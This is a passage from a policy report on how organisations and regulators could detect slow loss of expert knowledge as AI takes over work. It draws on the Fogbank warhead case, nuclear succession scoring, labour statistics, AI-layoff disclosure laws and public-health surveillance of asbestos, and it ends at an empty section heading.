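Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the government had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records of how. By 2000, when the refurbishment programme began, almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The only original facility left was a small pilot plant.

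Engineers reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank was too pure. The warhead needed an impurity that the old process had left in, according to a Los Alamos article described in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The original workers may not have known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing them before they retired might not have been enough.

NNSA needed about eight years, from 2000 to 2008, to get usable Fogbank, including the time to build a new facility. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million:

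- $22 million to fix production
- $23 million to develop an alternative material
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready while it waited

Lost knowledge explains only part of this. In 2000, NNSA had identified Fogbank as one of the programme's biggest risks, but it opened the new facility a year late and made too little use of the pilot plant. It also put off developing an alternative until 2007, partly because it was confident that the government could make Fogbank again, having done so before. GAO notes that the facility's delay matched the programme's almost exactly. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied having forgotten the recipe but conceded that retirements had made it harder to restart production.

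In the 1990s, the Department of Energy ran the weapons programme because NNSA did not yet exist. It could have spotted the loss of knowledge by tracking how many employees had ever made Fogbank and how long ago anyone last did. But NNSA later had seven years' warning from its own risk assessment and still ran late, so a better indicator might not have helped.

### Scoring the people who are about to leave

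Nuclear operators try to find such gaps before people retire. Since 1999, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), America's largest public power company, has asked its employees when they plan to retire, and about 80% answer, according to its *Knowledge Retention*. The TVA combines the answers with managers' ratings of how critical each job is. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* recommends a version of this method in which each person gets two scores from 1 to 5 and the manager multiplies them.

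| Score | Expected departure | How hard the knowledge is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Unique and undocumented, with 3–5 years' training needed |
| 4 | Third calendar year | Critical but partly documented or shared, with 2–4 years' training |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Documented or known to others on site, with 1–2 years' training |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Covered by clear procedures, with under a year's training |
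| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common among outside recruits |

A total of 20 or more calls for immediate action, 16 to 19 calls for a staffing plan, and 10 to 15 means managers should think ahead about how they will fill the post.

For example, a power plant might have three engineers. Anna retires this year and is the only person who understands the turbine controls, so she scores 5 × 5 = 25. Ben also retires this year, but his work follows clear procedures, so he scores 5 × 2 = 10. Carla is the only person who can diagnose faults in the cooling system, and she plans to leave in the fourth calendar year, so she scores 3 × 5 = 15.

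Carla's score is too low, because her successor needs three to five years of training and the plant should start now. In a year her score will reach 20, the level for immediate action, but by then she will have at most about three years left. The IAEA partly fixes this by recommending a plan for anyone who scores 5 for hard-to-replace knowledge, whatever their total. A simpler method would be to subtract the years of training a successor needs from the years the employee has left, and act before the result reaches zero.

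The method also identifies only people who might leave. A 40-year-old who has handed all her fault-finding to an AI system scores 1 for departure, so her total can't exceed 5 even if nobody else ever learned the work. Where AI is in use, managers should also record when each expert last did the task without it.

### Do the scores predict trouble?

The IAEA says the method has "proved its usefulness" at several nuclear plants, and many have adopted it, but this doesn't validate the scores. Validation would require comparing how many faults, delays and calls to retired colleagues followed the departures of high-scoring and low-scoring people. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

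The departure score can be inaccurate because it relies on expected retirement dates. In the 2005 fiscal year, 64% of TVA's retiring employees left earlier than they had said or than TVA had assumed, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006). Some employees were uneasy about how managers would use their answers about when they planned to retire.

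The other score depends on managers' judgement, and the IAEA warns that managers tend to overrate the knowledge of high performers. TVA's managers worried about losing an engineer, called Ron in their case notes, until they found that two or three colleagues knew each of his systems nearly as well. By contrast, a foreman called Byron could judge the corrosion inside a pipe by tapping it with a wrench and listening. TVA filmed him and had him coach several others. In both cases, TVA learned more from interviews about specific tasks than from the score.

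A high score does not ensure that managers act on it. TVA had assessed 2,600 employees by April 2005, and a year later its system listed 41 high-priority posts. The TVA Office of the Inspector General found that managers had sent no information about their plans for 18 of them. The Office's *Risk Mitigation Actions to Support Workforce Readiness and Availability* (2026) describes a similar problem with a broader workforce risk. TVA had completed 11 measures against that risk, but still put its probability at 70% and its cost at $300 million because it had not measured whether they helped.

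### AI can preserve knowledge as well as erode it

An organisation's experts have fewer people to teach if it hires fewer juniors, and they get less practice if AI does the work. The field evidence of knowledge loss comes mostly from individuals, such as the cancer specialists who told Ehsan and colleagues that their intuition was rusting. The researchers did not test whether the hospital could still plan treatments with the AI system off.

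The evidence that AI can spread knowledge is stronger. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, describe the rollout of an AI assistant to more than 5,000 customer support workers. The assistant, trained on successful workers' conversations, raised productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices and less skilled workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who published the original study in 2025, also looked at periods when the assistant failed. Workers who had used it still did better than before they had it, which suggests that they had learned something. But that assistant only suggested replies, and workers probably learn less from an AI agent that answers the customer itself.

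AI may also be better than experts at describing what experts do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read 320 tutoring conversations, with responses from both novices and expert teachers, and write a guide to correcting pupils' mistakes in mathematics. They gave each novice this guide, one based on interviews with experts, or no guide. On a ten-point scale, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below experts. The interview-based guide cut the gap to 0.43 points, and the AI's guide eliminated it.

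The advantage over the experts' guide came mainly from more caring replies, and the difference in usefulness could have been due to chance. The experiment was short and online, and GPT-4o did the main scoring, though the researchers report similar results with other models. Writing a kind reply to a child is also a very different task from making Fogbank.

Organisations are already trying to preserve knowledge this way:

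- Leading Japanese companies are running pilots to pass on veterans' knowledge before they retire, according to *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026).
- *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) tested an AI agent that questions employees to piece together scattered information about a company's databases. It recovered 94.9% of the information, but only in simulated companies.
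- Los Alamos has an AI tool called Terrier that searches more than two million weapons documents, most of whose authors have gone, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026). Staff estimated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the laboratory's documents. The laboratory gives no figures on how much the tool helps.

Such a search tool would help most where good records exist but people have forgotten them. The Rocky Flats plant documented how it made the plutonium cores of most American warheads. Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts that after the plant closed in 1989, the records went into a vault and people nearly forgot them. Fogbank is a harder case because some of the knowledge was never recorded, so no search could find it.

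Employees may also refuse to help. Ekelhart and colleagues warn that people withhold knowledge when they expect their employer to use it against them. At the hospital that Ehsan and colleagues studied, clinicians could see who had changed a treatment plan, when and why, but management could not. Clinicians considered this arrangement safe enough to use.

Knowledge stored in an AI system can also be hard to extract. In an example from Ekelhart and colleagues, a support worker corrects the assistant by approving an exception for a customer in hardship. The correction becomes an approved example, then training data, and finally part of a new model. The company keeps the benefit when the worker leaves, but may no longer be able to find or remove that contribution. If a supplier controls the model, the company could lose the knowledge by changing supplier.

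### What a regulator could ask for

Five measures would cover most of this. Some allow fair comparisons between organisations, but others are useful mainly for tracking one organisation over time.

| Measure | What to record | Comparable between organisations? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical tasks that only one or two people can do | People who have done each task without AI in the past year | Only if the regulator sets the list of tasks |
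| Time to fill senior posts | Days until a qualified person starts | Mostly, within one occupation and region |
| Handovers completed before departure | Share of leavers whose successor first did the task alone | Only with a common test of success |
| Time to restore service with the AI system off | Hours until staff reach a fixed minimum service | Only with the same scenario and minimum |
| Dependence on one supplier | Share of critical tasks that would stop if the supplier failed | Yes, if the regulator sets the list of tasks |

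Counting the people who can do each task is probably the best place to start, because it takes little effort and can reveal a problem before anyone leaves. The IAEA gives the example of a five-person unit that needs two people who can handle licensing. It has three, but two of them will move to other jobs within six months, leaving it one short. Results are hard to compare if organisations choose their own critical tasks, because one that lists 200 will probably report more gaps than one that lists 20, even if it is better prepared. The nuclear industry's risk scores are also hard to compare, since each manager may rate people differently.

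Time to fill senior posts is easier to compare, but employers can improve it by poaching. In the first half of its 2006 fiscal year, TVA hired 279 experienced people and only 114 trainees. An employer that recruits this way may fill its posts quickly while the profession runs short of experienced people. Time to fill also doesn't measure whether the new person knows how the organisation works.

Handover figures can mislead if managers count paperwork. The IAEA suggests treating a programme as successful if staff complete more than 80% of their knowledge-retention plans. But staff can complete a plan by writing a document that nobody can use, so the successor should have to do the task while the expert is still there to correct mistakes.

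Supplier dependence can stay hidden when two products run on the same underlying model. A hospital might think it has a backup, then lose both products at once. A supplier can also lose its own experts. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, the South African power company, has a section on this risk.

### Exercises with the AI system off

Sampling unaided work shows whether each person can still do a task, but it takes an exercise to show whether they can run the whole service together. Financial regulators already require something similar. British banks must decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate and test whether they can stay within that limit. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to test their technology and keep a register of their technology suppliers. These rules mainly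 concern failures of technology, so a firm could meet them by switching to a second AI system without finding out what its staff can do unaided.

A claims office that uses AI might have 40 staff and set a minimum of 300 urgent cases a day. In its first exercise with the AI off, each person settles 10 cases a day, for a total of 400. Three years later, the office settles 280, which is below its minimum. If it still has 40 staff, each now settles 7 cases, and they may have lost knowledge. If it has 28 staff who each settle 10, they are as fast as before, but there are too few of them. The regulator therefore needs the number of staff and their error rate as well as the total.

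The details of the exercise affect the result:

- The people on duty should take part, because managers would otherwise pick their best staff.
- The scenario should include a rare task, since people may remember the routine ones.
- Someone should check for AI inside email, search and other software, or staff will use it without realising.
- Where an error could hurt someone, staff should work on copies of past cases.

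The organisation should then repeat the exercise with its backup AI system. If the backup restores the service within an hour and doesn't depend on the same model, data centre or supplier, the loss of unaided ability matters much less. The regulator should still record the two recovery times separately, because an attack or a network failure could stop both systems.

Neither result shows whether AI has preserved an expert's knowledge. To test that, the organisation could keep using the AI while the expert is away for two weeks and can't be contacted. If work stops, the AI has not replaced what the expert knows. If work continues, the organisation has learned only that it can manage two ordinary weeks without the expert, so it should also give the remaining staff some of the hardest cases the expert has handled.

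## What existing statistics can and cannot show

Official statistics cover who works where much better than what those people can do. No country regularly tests the skills of whole professions without AI. But all rich countries count their workers, and these counts could show that a profession is failing to replace its experts, provided they record occupation and age together and stay comparable for decades.

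Publishing statistics quickly matters less than much of the debate about AI and jobs suggests. In the hypothetical occupation whose intake fell by 20%, the number of experts took 17.5 years to fall by 5%. A reliable annual count would still be early enough if it came out nine months late.

### The main official sources

| Source | What it counts | What it lacks | Frequency and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
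| **United States** | | | |
| Current Population Survey (household survey) | Work by occupation and age | Enough people to track small groups | Monthly, within weeks |
| Current Employment Statistics (employer payroll survey) | Jobs by industry | Occupation, age | Monthly, within weeks |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Vacancies, hires, quits and layoffs by industry | Occupation, age | Monthly, about five weeks |
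| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Jobs and pay in about 830 occupations | Age | Yearly, about a year |
| Unemployment-insurance wage records | Nearly all employees, with employer and pay | Occupation, in most states | Quarterly, six months to a year |
| American Community Survey | Work by occupation and age | Date of entry into the occupation | Yearly, about nine months |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms' use of AI | Details of their workers | Every two weeks |
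| Registered apprenticeship records | Apprentices by occupation | Full detail from some states | Several times a year |
| **United Kingdom** | | | |
| Labour Force Survey | Work by occupation and age | Enough respondents | Monthly, about six weeks |
| Payroll tax data | Employees and pay by age and industry | Occupation, self-employed people | Monthly, about three weeks |
| Apprenticeship statistics (England) | Starts and completions by occupation and age | Other routes into work | Several times a year, a few months |
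| **EU and Germany** | | | |
| EU Labour Force Survey | Work by occupation and age | Enough people to track small groups | Quarterly, about three months |
| Eurostat survey of firms' technology use | AI use in firms with at least ten staff | Details of their workers | Yearly |
| German employment register | Employees by occupation, age and employer | Self-employed people, career civil servants | Monthly or quarterly, up to six months |

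American employer data record occupation and age in separate sources. If a law firm replaces ten graduates with ten experienced lawyers, neither the payroll survey nor the occupational survey will show a change. The Census Bureau links unemployment-insurance records to people's ages, so its figures could show that law firms are hiring fewer people aged 22 to 24, but not whether they are hiring fewer lawyers or fewer receptionists. The occupational survey also pools three years of employers' answers, which makes a sudden fall in employment look gradual.

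Germany's social insurance register combines occupation, age and employer for most of the workforce, because employers must state each employee's occupation when they report to the system. It leaves out many of the most senior people in some professions, such as law firm partners, because they are self-employed. The occupation codes can also go out of date if an employer forgets to update them when someone changes roles. Even so, a regulator could use the register to draw a yearly age pyramid of employed accountants.

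*New insights on labour market dynamics from UK Linked Employer-Employee Data (LEED)* (2026) introduces a dataset in which the UK's Office for National Statistics has joined payroll records to its register of businesses, giving monthly hires and departures by age and by industry. Employers hired fewer people in every age group after 2022, with the largest decline among those under 25, and overall hiring fell most in business and professional services. Departures fell too, so the lower hiring rate partly reflects people staying in their jobs. The figures for February 2026 came out in late November, which is slow for a monthly series but fast enough for tracking the supply of experts. British payroll returns also don't include occupation, which is a bigger problem than the delay.

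### Why a monthly survey cannot track young accountants

The American household survey covers about 60,000 households a month. At recent response rates, each adult who takes part represents about 3,500 people. If 100,000 people aged 22 to 25 worked as accountants, the survey would include about 29 of them.

Even if nothing changed, chance alone would move the estimate between 64,000 and 139,000 in about 95% of months. A real decline of a fifth would remove about six people from the sample, which is hardly more than the ordinary month-to-month variation.

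Combining 12 months of the survey helps less than combining 12 separate samples would, because the Census Bureau interviews the same households up to eight times. A year of surveys contains only about 100 different young accountants, so a decline of a fifth could still be due to chance.

The American Community Survey covers about 1% of the population each year, so it would include roughly 1,000 of these accountants, enough to make a decline of a fifth easy to see. It is therefore the best existing American source for following entry into a particular occupation, even though it showed a much smaller gap between exposed and unexposed young workers than the ADP payroll records did. Its main weakness for this purpose is that it doesn't record when people entered the occupation, so a 40-year-old who has just retrained looks the same as one with 18 years' experience.

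Small samples can also produce alarming headlines. The AI and Future of Work Unit cites official estimates that the number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming in Britain fell by 44% in 2024. A fall that large might be real, but the estimates come from a household survey that reaches few young programmers, so the exact figure is not a reliable measure of how much junior hiring fell. The unit warns against attributing the fall directly to AI.

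### Falling response rates and unstable funding

Fewer people and firms answer official surveys than before. The response rate of the American household survey fell from nearly 90% in 2013 to below 70% in 2025. The job-openings survey's rate has roughly halved since before the pandemic, to about a third. In Britain, only about 17% of the households selected for the Labour Force Survey answered in the third quarter of 2023, and ONS suspended the main estimates that October. It brought them back in 2024 with new weights, but labelled them as statistics still in development.

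A lower response rate makes estimates less precise and can also bias them. If recent graduates who can't find work move back in with their parents and stop answering surveys, the surveys will undercount them. Statisticians correct for age, sex and region, but they can't correct for characteristics they don't observe.

Money and politics add to the risk. The budget of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has grown more slowly than prices since about 2010, and the administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut it further. In 2025 the bureau stopped collecting price data in three cities because it lacked the resources. That August, President Trump dismissed its commissioner after a weak jobs report. In October a government shutdown prevented the household survey from taking place, so there is no US unemployment rate for that month.

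For tracking a harm that takes decades to appear, a change in definitions is a bigger problem than a missing month of data. Australia's statistical office is replacing its classification of occupations in 2026, and other countries replace theirs about once a decade. If "legal clerk" becomes two occupations halfway through a 15-year decline, somebody has to reconstruct the old category to measure the full trend. Statistical offices can reduce this problem by coding a sample of workers under both systems for a year or two.

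### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of AI adoption by firms depend heavily on what the survey asks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of nearly 6,000 senior executives surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said their firms actively used AI. The AI and Future of Work Unit, citing a 2025 ONS survey, reports that only about one in five British firms used AI or planned to. That rate rose from 14% of the smallest firms to 36% of those with at least 250 employees, so a survey with a larger share of large firms will find a higher rate.

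A yes-or-no question also does not measure how much a firm uses AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, executives' own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that adoption is growing rapidly but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Even figures from the same survey may not be comparable over time, because the questions can change. In late 2025 the US Census Bureau widened its question from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in any business function. Measured use jumped, but this doesn't show a sudden rise in adoption. A more useful question for detecting slow-onset harm would be which tasks a firm's junior staff no longer do, and firms could answer it for each occupation they recruit.

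### Private data are fast but belong to someone else

Payroll records provide much larger samples. The ADP sample that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used would contain roughly 3,000 of the 100,000 young accountants, about a hundred times as many as the household survey. The results are therefore precise for ADP's clients, but those clients may not be typical of American employers.

LinkedIn has job titles and career histories for hundreds of millions of people, which payroll records lack. But people write their own profiles, some update them months late, and many never create one. LinkedIn also decides which jobs count as entry-level, and if it changed that rule, junior hiring could suddenly appear to rise or fall.

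AI companies can see what people use their systems for. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies that sort conversations by task, and such data could show people going from occasional help with a task to delegating it completely, long before employment changes. The data usually can't show who is asking. A request to check a lease might come from a lawyer, a tenant or a law student, and only one of those is relevant to the supply of lawyers. Each company also sees only its own customers, so a firm that changes supplier would look to its old supplier as if it had stopped using AI.

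These private data sources depend on their owners' consent. In 2025, according to press reports, ADP stopped giving the Federal Reserve detailed payroll data that it had shared for years. Shortly afterward, the government shutdown interrupted the official figures, when the central bank would have needed ADP's data most. A regulator could use private data to spot a change quickly, but would have to confirm it with an official series. Any contract for private data should require the owner to give notice before changing a definition or withdrawing.

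### Britain's AI and the Future of Work Unit

Britain set up its AI and Future of Work Unit in January 2026, with an advisory panel that includes business and trade unions. Mike Clancy, a union leader on the panel, asked for a workforce plan so that cutting junior posts now does not cause a shortage of highly skilled people later (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*).

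The unit proposed to monitor six things: what AI can do, how widely people use it, how jobs are changing, who gains and loses, the wider economy, and new kinds of work. The fourth includes how early-career workers fare compared with experienced ones, which is close to the information needed for early warning of expert shortages. None of the six covers people's skill without AI or the quality of human checks. The unit said its specific measures were still being developed, and publication depended on agreement across government.

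In June the government folded the unit into a larger body, the AI Economics Institute, chaired by the economist Simon Johnson. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) says that the institute will keep the unit's access to LinkedIn data and work with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft on evidence about AI use. It also acknowledges that "any single platform sees only a partial picture". The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) includes plans to link public and private data and build dashboards for government departments. Combining sources is the right approach to the gaps described above, because neither payroll records nor AI companies' logs are enough alone.

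Companies will contribute only limited data. Under the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), 37 organisations, including the law firm Linklaters and the bank HSBC, promised to share aggregated data on how they use AI. The agreement is voluntary and firms "remain in control of what they choose to provide", so a law firm could report a successful new contract-review system and leave out how many graduates it hires. Several signatories, such as Microsoft and Salesforce, also sell AI products.

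It is hard to tell how much monitoring has begun. In November 2026 an MP asked what the government was doing to monitor AI's effects on graduate and entry-level jobs. The government replied that it is "actively monitoring" AI's impact and that an institute will get another £23 million, but it named no measure of graduate or entry-level jobs (UK Parliament, *Labour Market*, 2026).

According to a freedom-of-information response from ONS (2026), the education department has discontinued its graduate employment statistics based on the Labour Force Survey and replaced them with figures from another source. ONS now asks businesses which roles AI has affected most and how it has affected their headcount. The question about roles could help identify professions that need closer attention, but the question about headcount has the same weakness as every survey in which employers judge the effect of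 AI themselves.

### Australia combines several indicators

Australia has published a more complete framework than Britain has so far. DEWR's *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, asks whether employment has grown more slowly in AI-exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release. Its method has three parts:

1. **Descriptive indicators.** The department compares measures such as unemployment, hiring and the mix of occupations with their values in November 2022 and their usual range before the pandemic.
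2. **A statistical model.** Using quarterly data on 355 occupations since 2015, it estimates how far employment in exposed occupations has departed from its earlier trend.
3. **Robustness tests.** It repeats the analysis with other exposure scores, dates and methods to see whether the result survives.

The first part shows little disruption. Unemployment was 4.2% in February 2026, lower than at any time in the decade before the pandemic. The mix of occupations was changing no faster than usual. Employment of people aged 20 to 24 had grown slightly faster than that of older workers, and a larger share of young graduates had degree-level jobs. The number of software programmers, an occupation often expected to shrink first, had risen by 25% since November 2022.

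Only 4.2% of workers had started with their employer in the previous three months, down from 5.5% in November 2022 and a pre-pandemic average of 5.1%. But this share had been falling gradually for years and had also been low in early 2020, and higher interest rates could explain some of the recent decline.

Employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. In DEWR's model, an occupation whose exposure was one standard deviation above average had about 2% fewer workers than its earlier trend implied. This result was not statistically significant when DEWR used either of two alternative exposure scores or left the pandemic years out of the earlier trend. DEWR treats the finding as a reason to keep monitoring, which seems right.

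The "usual range" covers the middle 80% of earlier readings, so an indicator would be outside it about a fifth of the time even if nothing had changed. With ten unrelated indicators, the chance of at least one being outside would be almost 90%. Real indicators tend to move together, which lowers that chance. DEWR relies on judgement instead of an automatic alarm, but a regulator who copied the framework and added an alarm would need a much wider range.

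The framework also can't test for the most worrying American finding, the decline in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, because most of its data come from a household survey too small to divide finely by both age and occupation. A rise in the number of 22-year-old teachers could therefore hide a fall in the number of 22-year-old accountants. DEWR cites a 2026 working paper by Gross, which used linked Australian administrative records and found that exposed occupations had done no worse overall, but that there were some signs of lower hiring among their younger workers. The department may add payroll tax data later, which would allow regular monitoring of young workers by occupation.

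DEWR plans quarterly updates, but the change in occupation codes ruled out any before late 2026. The framework leaves out firms' use of AI and changes in the skills that jobs require. It could show that Australia has fewer junior accountants, but not that the remaining ones are learning less.

### Asking employers whether AI caused job cuts

American lawmakers have concentrated more on asking employers directly. The table lists the main proposals and laws.

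| Measure | What it would collect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | AI-related layoffs at companies and federal agencies, for a public report | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026; not yet law |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (federal) | AI questions in federal surveys; moves between jobs that AI affects | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
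| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Yearly reports on AI's effects on hiring and business practices | Passed by the legislature in June 2026; awaiting signature in August |
| Layoff notices (New York) | Whether a layoff is related to AI | In force since 2025 |
| Layoff notices (Connecticut) | Whether a layoff is related to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| SB 951 (California) | AI's role in mass layoffs, with a quarterly state summary | Signed in September 2026; applies from July 2027 |

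The New York bill is the most relevant to slow-onset harm because it covers hiring as well as layoffs. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The PREPARE Act could also help if its survey questions separated junior from senior jobs. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, California's law adds disclosures to existing layoff notices but doesn't change which employers must file them. An accounting firm that stops recruiting graduates without laying anyone off would still not have to file a notice.

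GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief on six federal bills, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. As with graduate hiring, the causes can overlap. A firm that is losing clients may buy an AI system and cut jobs at the same time. Its managers may not know how many of the cuts AI caused, and two of them could fill in the same form differently in good faith.

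New York's experience supports this doubt. The state began asking about AI on its layoff notices in 2025, and a year later no employer had cited it on one, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet in the first 11 months of 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI, 21% of all the cuts it recorded. New York has about 6% of American jobs, so its proportional share would be almost 9,000. Some of those cuts would be too small to require a notice, but it is hard to believe that all were.

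Investors may like to hear that a firm is automating, but saying so in a filing to a labour department could attract attention from regulators and unions. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, also complains that New York gave no clear guidance on what counts. Neither zero nor 142,393 is therefore a good estimate of how many jobs AI has replaced.

The Challenger figure is also small compared with ordinary turnover. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so the cuts attributed to AI would be less than 1% of the total. The sharp rise from 54,694 over the same period in 2025 could mean that AI is replacing more workers, that firms have become more willing to say so, or both.

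Anonymous surveys remove some of these incentives. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on employment at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% on average over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

Even a 0.7% cut in headcount could matter for the supply of experts. If juniors make up 5% of a firm's staff and the whole cut falls on them, the firm loses 14% of its juniors. A question about total headcount would not reveal this. A better question would ask employers how many people without experience they hired into each occupation this year and how many they plan to hire next year. Employers can answer that without deciding what AI caused.

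### Which indicators could exist soon

| Indicator | What is available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentices and trainees by occupation | Yearly counts, especially good in Germany | Comparable counts for professions without apprenticeships |
| Age pyramid by occupation | American Community Survey, German register, some professional registers | Years of experience |
| Entrants compared with expected retirements | Rough estimates from age and occupation | Actual dates of entry and exit |
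| Junior hiring by firms' use of AI | Payroll records and business surveys, held separately | A link between them, and occupation |
| Where missing juniors go | Payroll, tax and education records | A link across jobs and years |
| Time to competence | Almost nothing outside a few licensed jobs | A fixed standard and the date each person reaches it |
| Unaided skill | One-off studies, some clinical registries | Repeated tests with the AI off |
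| Catch rate for AI errors | Experiments and separate tests inside organisations | Repeated tests with comparable errors |

A statistical office could publish the first three now in rough form. It could start with 20 or 30 occupations where beginners' work is highly exposed to AI and mistakes have serious consequences, and publish the number of people in each age group every year. Professional bodies could improve these figures cheaply, because many already record when each member qualified. They would need to separate practising members from those who only keep up their registration.

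Linking records would take longer but would answer more questions. For example, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) could link firms' survey answers about AI to its new data on hires and departures. It could then check whether firms that adopted AI went on to hire fewer people under 25 than similar firms that hadn't. If employers also added an occupation code to their payroll returns, the ONS could make the comparison for a single occupation, such as accountants. Employers would object to the extra work, and some would choose codes carelessly, but German employers already report occupation codes.

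Linked records need strict protection, because a person's age, employer, pay and occupation can identify them even without a name. Researchers could work inside a secure system that releases only totals. The small groups that are hardest to protect, such as three trainee actuaries in one town, matter little for a national warning.

Linking records can't produce the last three indicators, because they require testing people. A regulator with a limited budget should probably start these tests before improving the headcounts. Researchers can often reconstruct past employment from tax and payroll records, but they can't go back and test how well people worked in 2026.

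## What public-health surveillance teaches about long-delayed harms

Health authorities have dealt with delayed harms for more than a century, including those from asbestos dust, which can kill people 40 years after they inhale it. Their main tool is surveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of data to guide action. Surveillance has worked well for some slow hazards and badly for others, largely depending on whether anyone measured exposure as well as counting victims.

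### How surveillance works

A surveillance system repeats four steps:

1. **Case definition.** An authority decides exactly what counts as a case, for example which symptoms and laboratory results, and how certain the diagnosis must be.
2. **Reporting.** Doctors, laboratories and others send in the cases they find.
3. **Analysis.** Statisticians compare the numbers with earlier periods, other places and other groups.
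4. **Response.** The authority warns people, treats them or removes the cause, then checks whether the numbers fall.

In 1983, health officials in Kentucky asked for reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them. The effort cost $4,299 and found nine extra cases. Officials treated those patients' contacts, which prevented an estimated seven more cases.

That example comes from *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The guidelines give nine criteria for evaluating a system. The last column of the table adds ways an AI monitoring system could fail each one.

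| Criterion | Meaning | A possible failure with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | The system is easy to run | Every hospital has to complete a 40-page form |
| Flexibility | It can adapt to new needs | Its categories don't cover new kinds of AI agent |
| Data quality | Records are complete and correct | Staff leave "AI used?" blank |
| Acceptability | People are willing to take part | Doctors fear that the results will harm their careers |
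| Sensitivity | It detects a large share of real cases or outbreaks | It counts only errors that led to lawsuits |
| Predictive value positive | A large share of its reports or alarms are true | Most alarms turn out to be software updates |
| Representativeness | The data reflect the whole population | Only large teaching hospitals take part |
| Timeliness | Each step is fast enough to allow action | Results arrive after the trainees have qualified |
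| Stability | It keeps running reliably | Funding ends after three years |

Making a system more sensitive can produce more false alarms. Suppose skills are falling at 10 of 100 hospitals. A system that raises 12 alarms, 8 of them true, has a sensitivity of 80% and a predictive value of 67%. A more easily triggered system might find all 10 hospitals but raise 30 alarms, for a predictive value of 33%.

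A surveillance system that misses many cases can still show a trend if it misses about the same share every year. Publicity can change that share, because people report more of whatever they have just read about.

How fast a surveillance system needs to be depends on the hazard. German and colleagues cite one that typically took 11 days to alert officials to a case of shigellosis, a bowel infection, by which time the patient could have started a chain of infections. They advise that when disease appears long after exposure, rapid data on exposure may matter more than rapid reports of illness, because officials can use the exposure data to prevent the disease.

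### Asbestos: 101 years from warning to ban

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that a year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw an asbestos worker with lung disease who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but added that the disease had become less likely because factories were taking more trouble over dust. Nobody checked the man's story or examined the other workers at his factory.

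In the first proper survey of asbestos workers, in 1930, British government inspectors examined 363 people. They found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job and in none of those with less than four. The survey probably underestimated the disease because it left out workers who had quit due to ill health. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but prosecuted only two cases in the next 37 years.

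Lung cancer typically developed 20 to 25 years after first exposure to asbestos, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. In 1960 researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, all but two in people with earlier contact with asbestos. Even this small number was convincing because mesothelioma is extremely rare without asbestos. Showing that asbestos also caused lung cancer was harder because smoking was causing so much of it. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999.

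Throughout this period, companies could say that the evidence came from older, worse working conditions. Dust levels kept falling, so by the time anyone knew how the dust of 1930 had affected workers, those working in 1955 were exposed to less of it, and nobody could yet know how the lower levels would affect them. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in knowledge the "latency lacuna" and think it is a major reason why prevention often comes too late.

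### Forecasting deaths from birth cohorts

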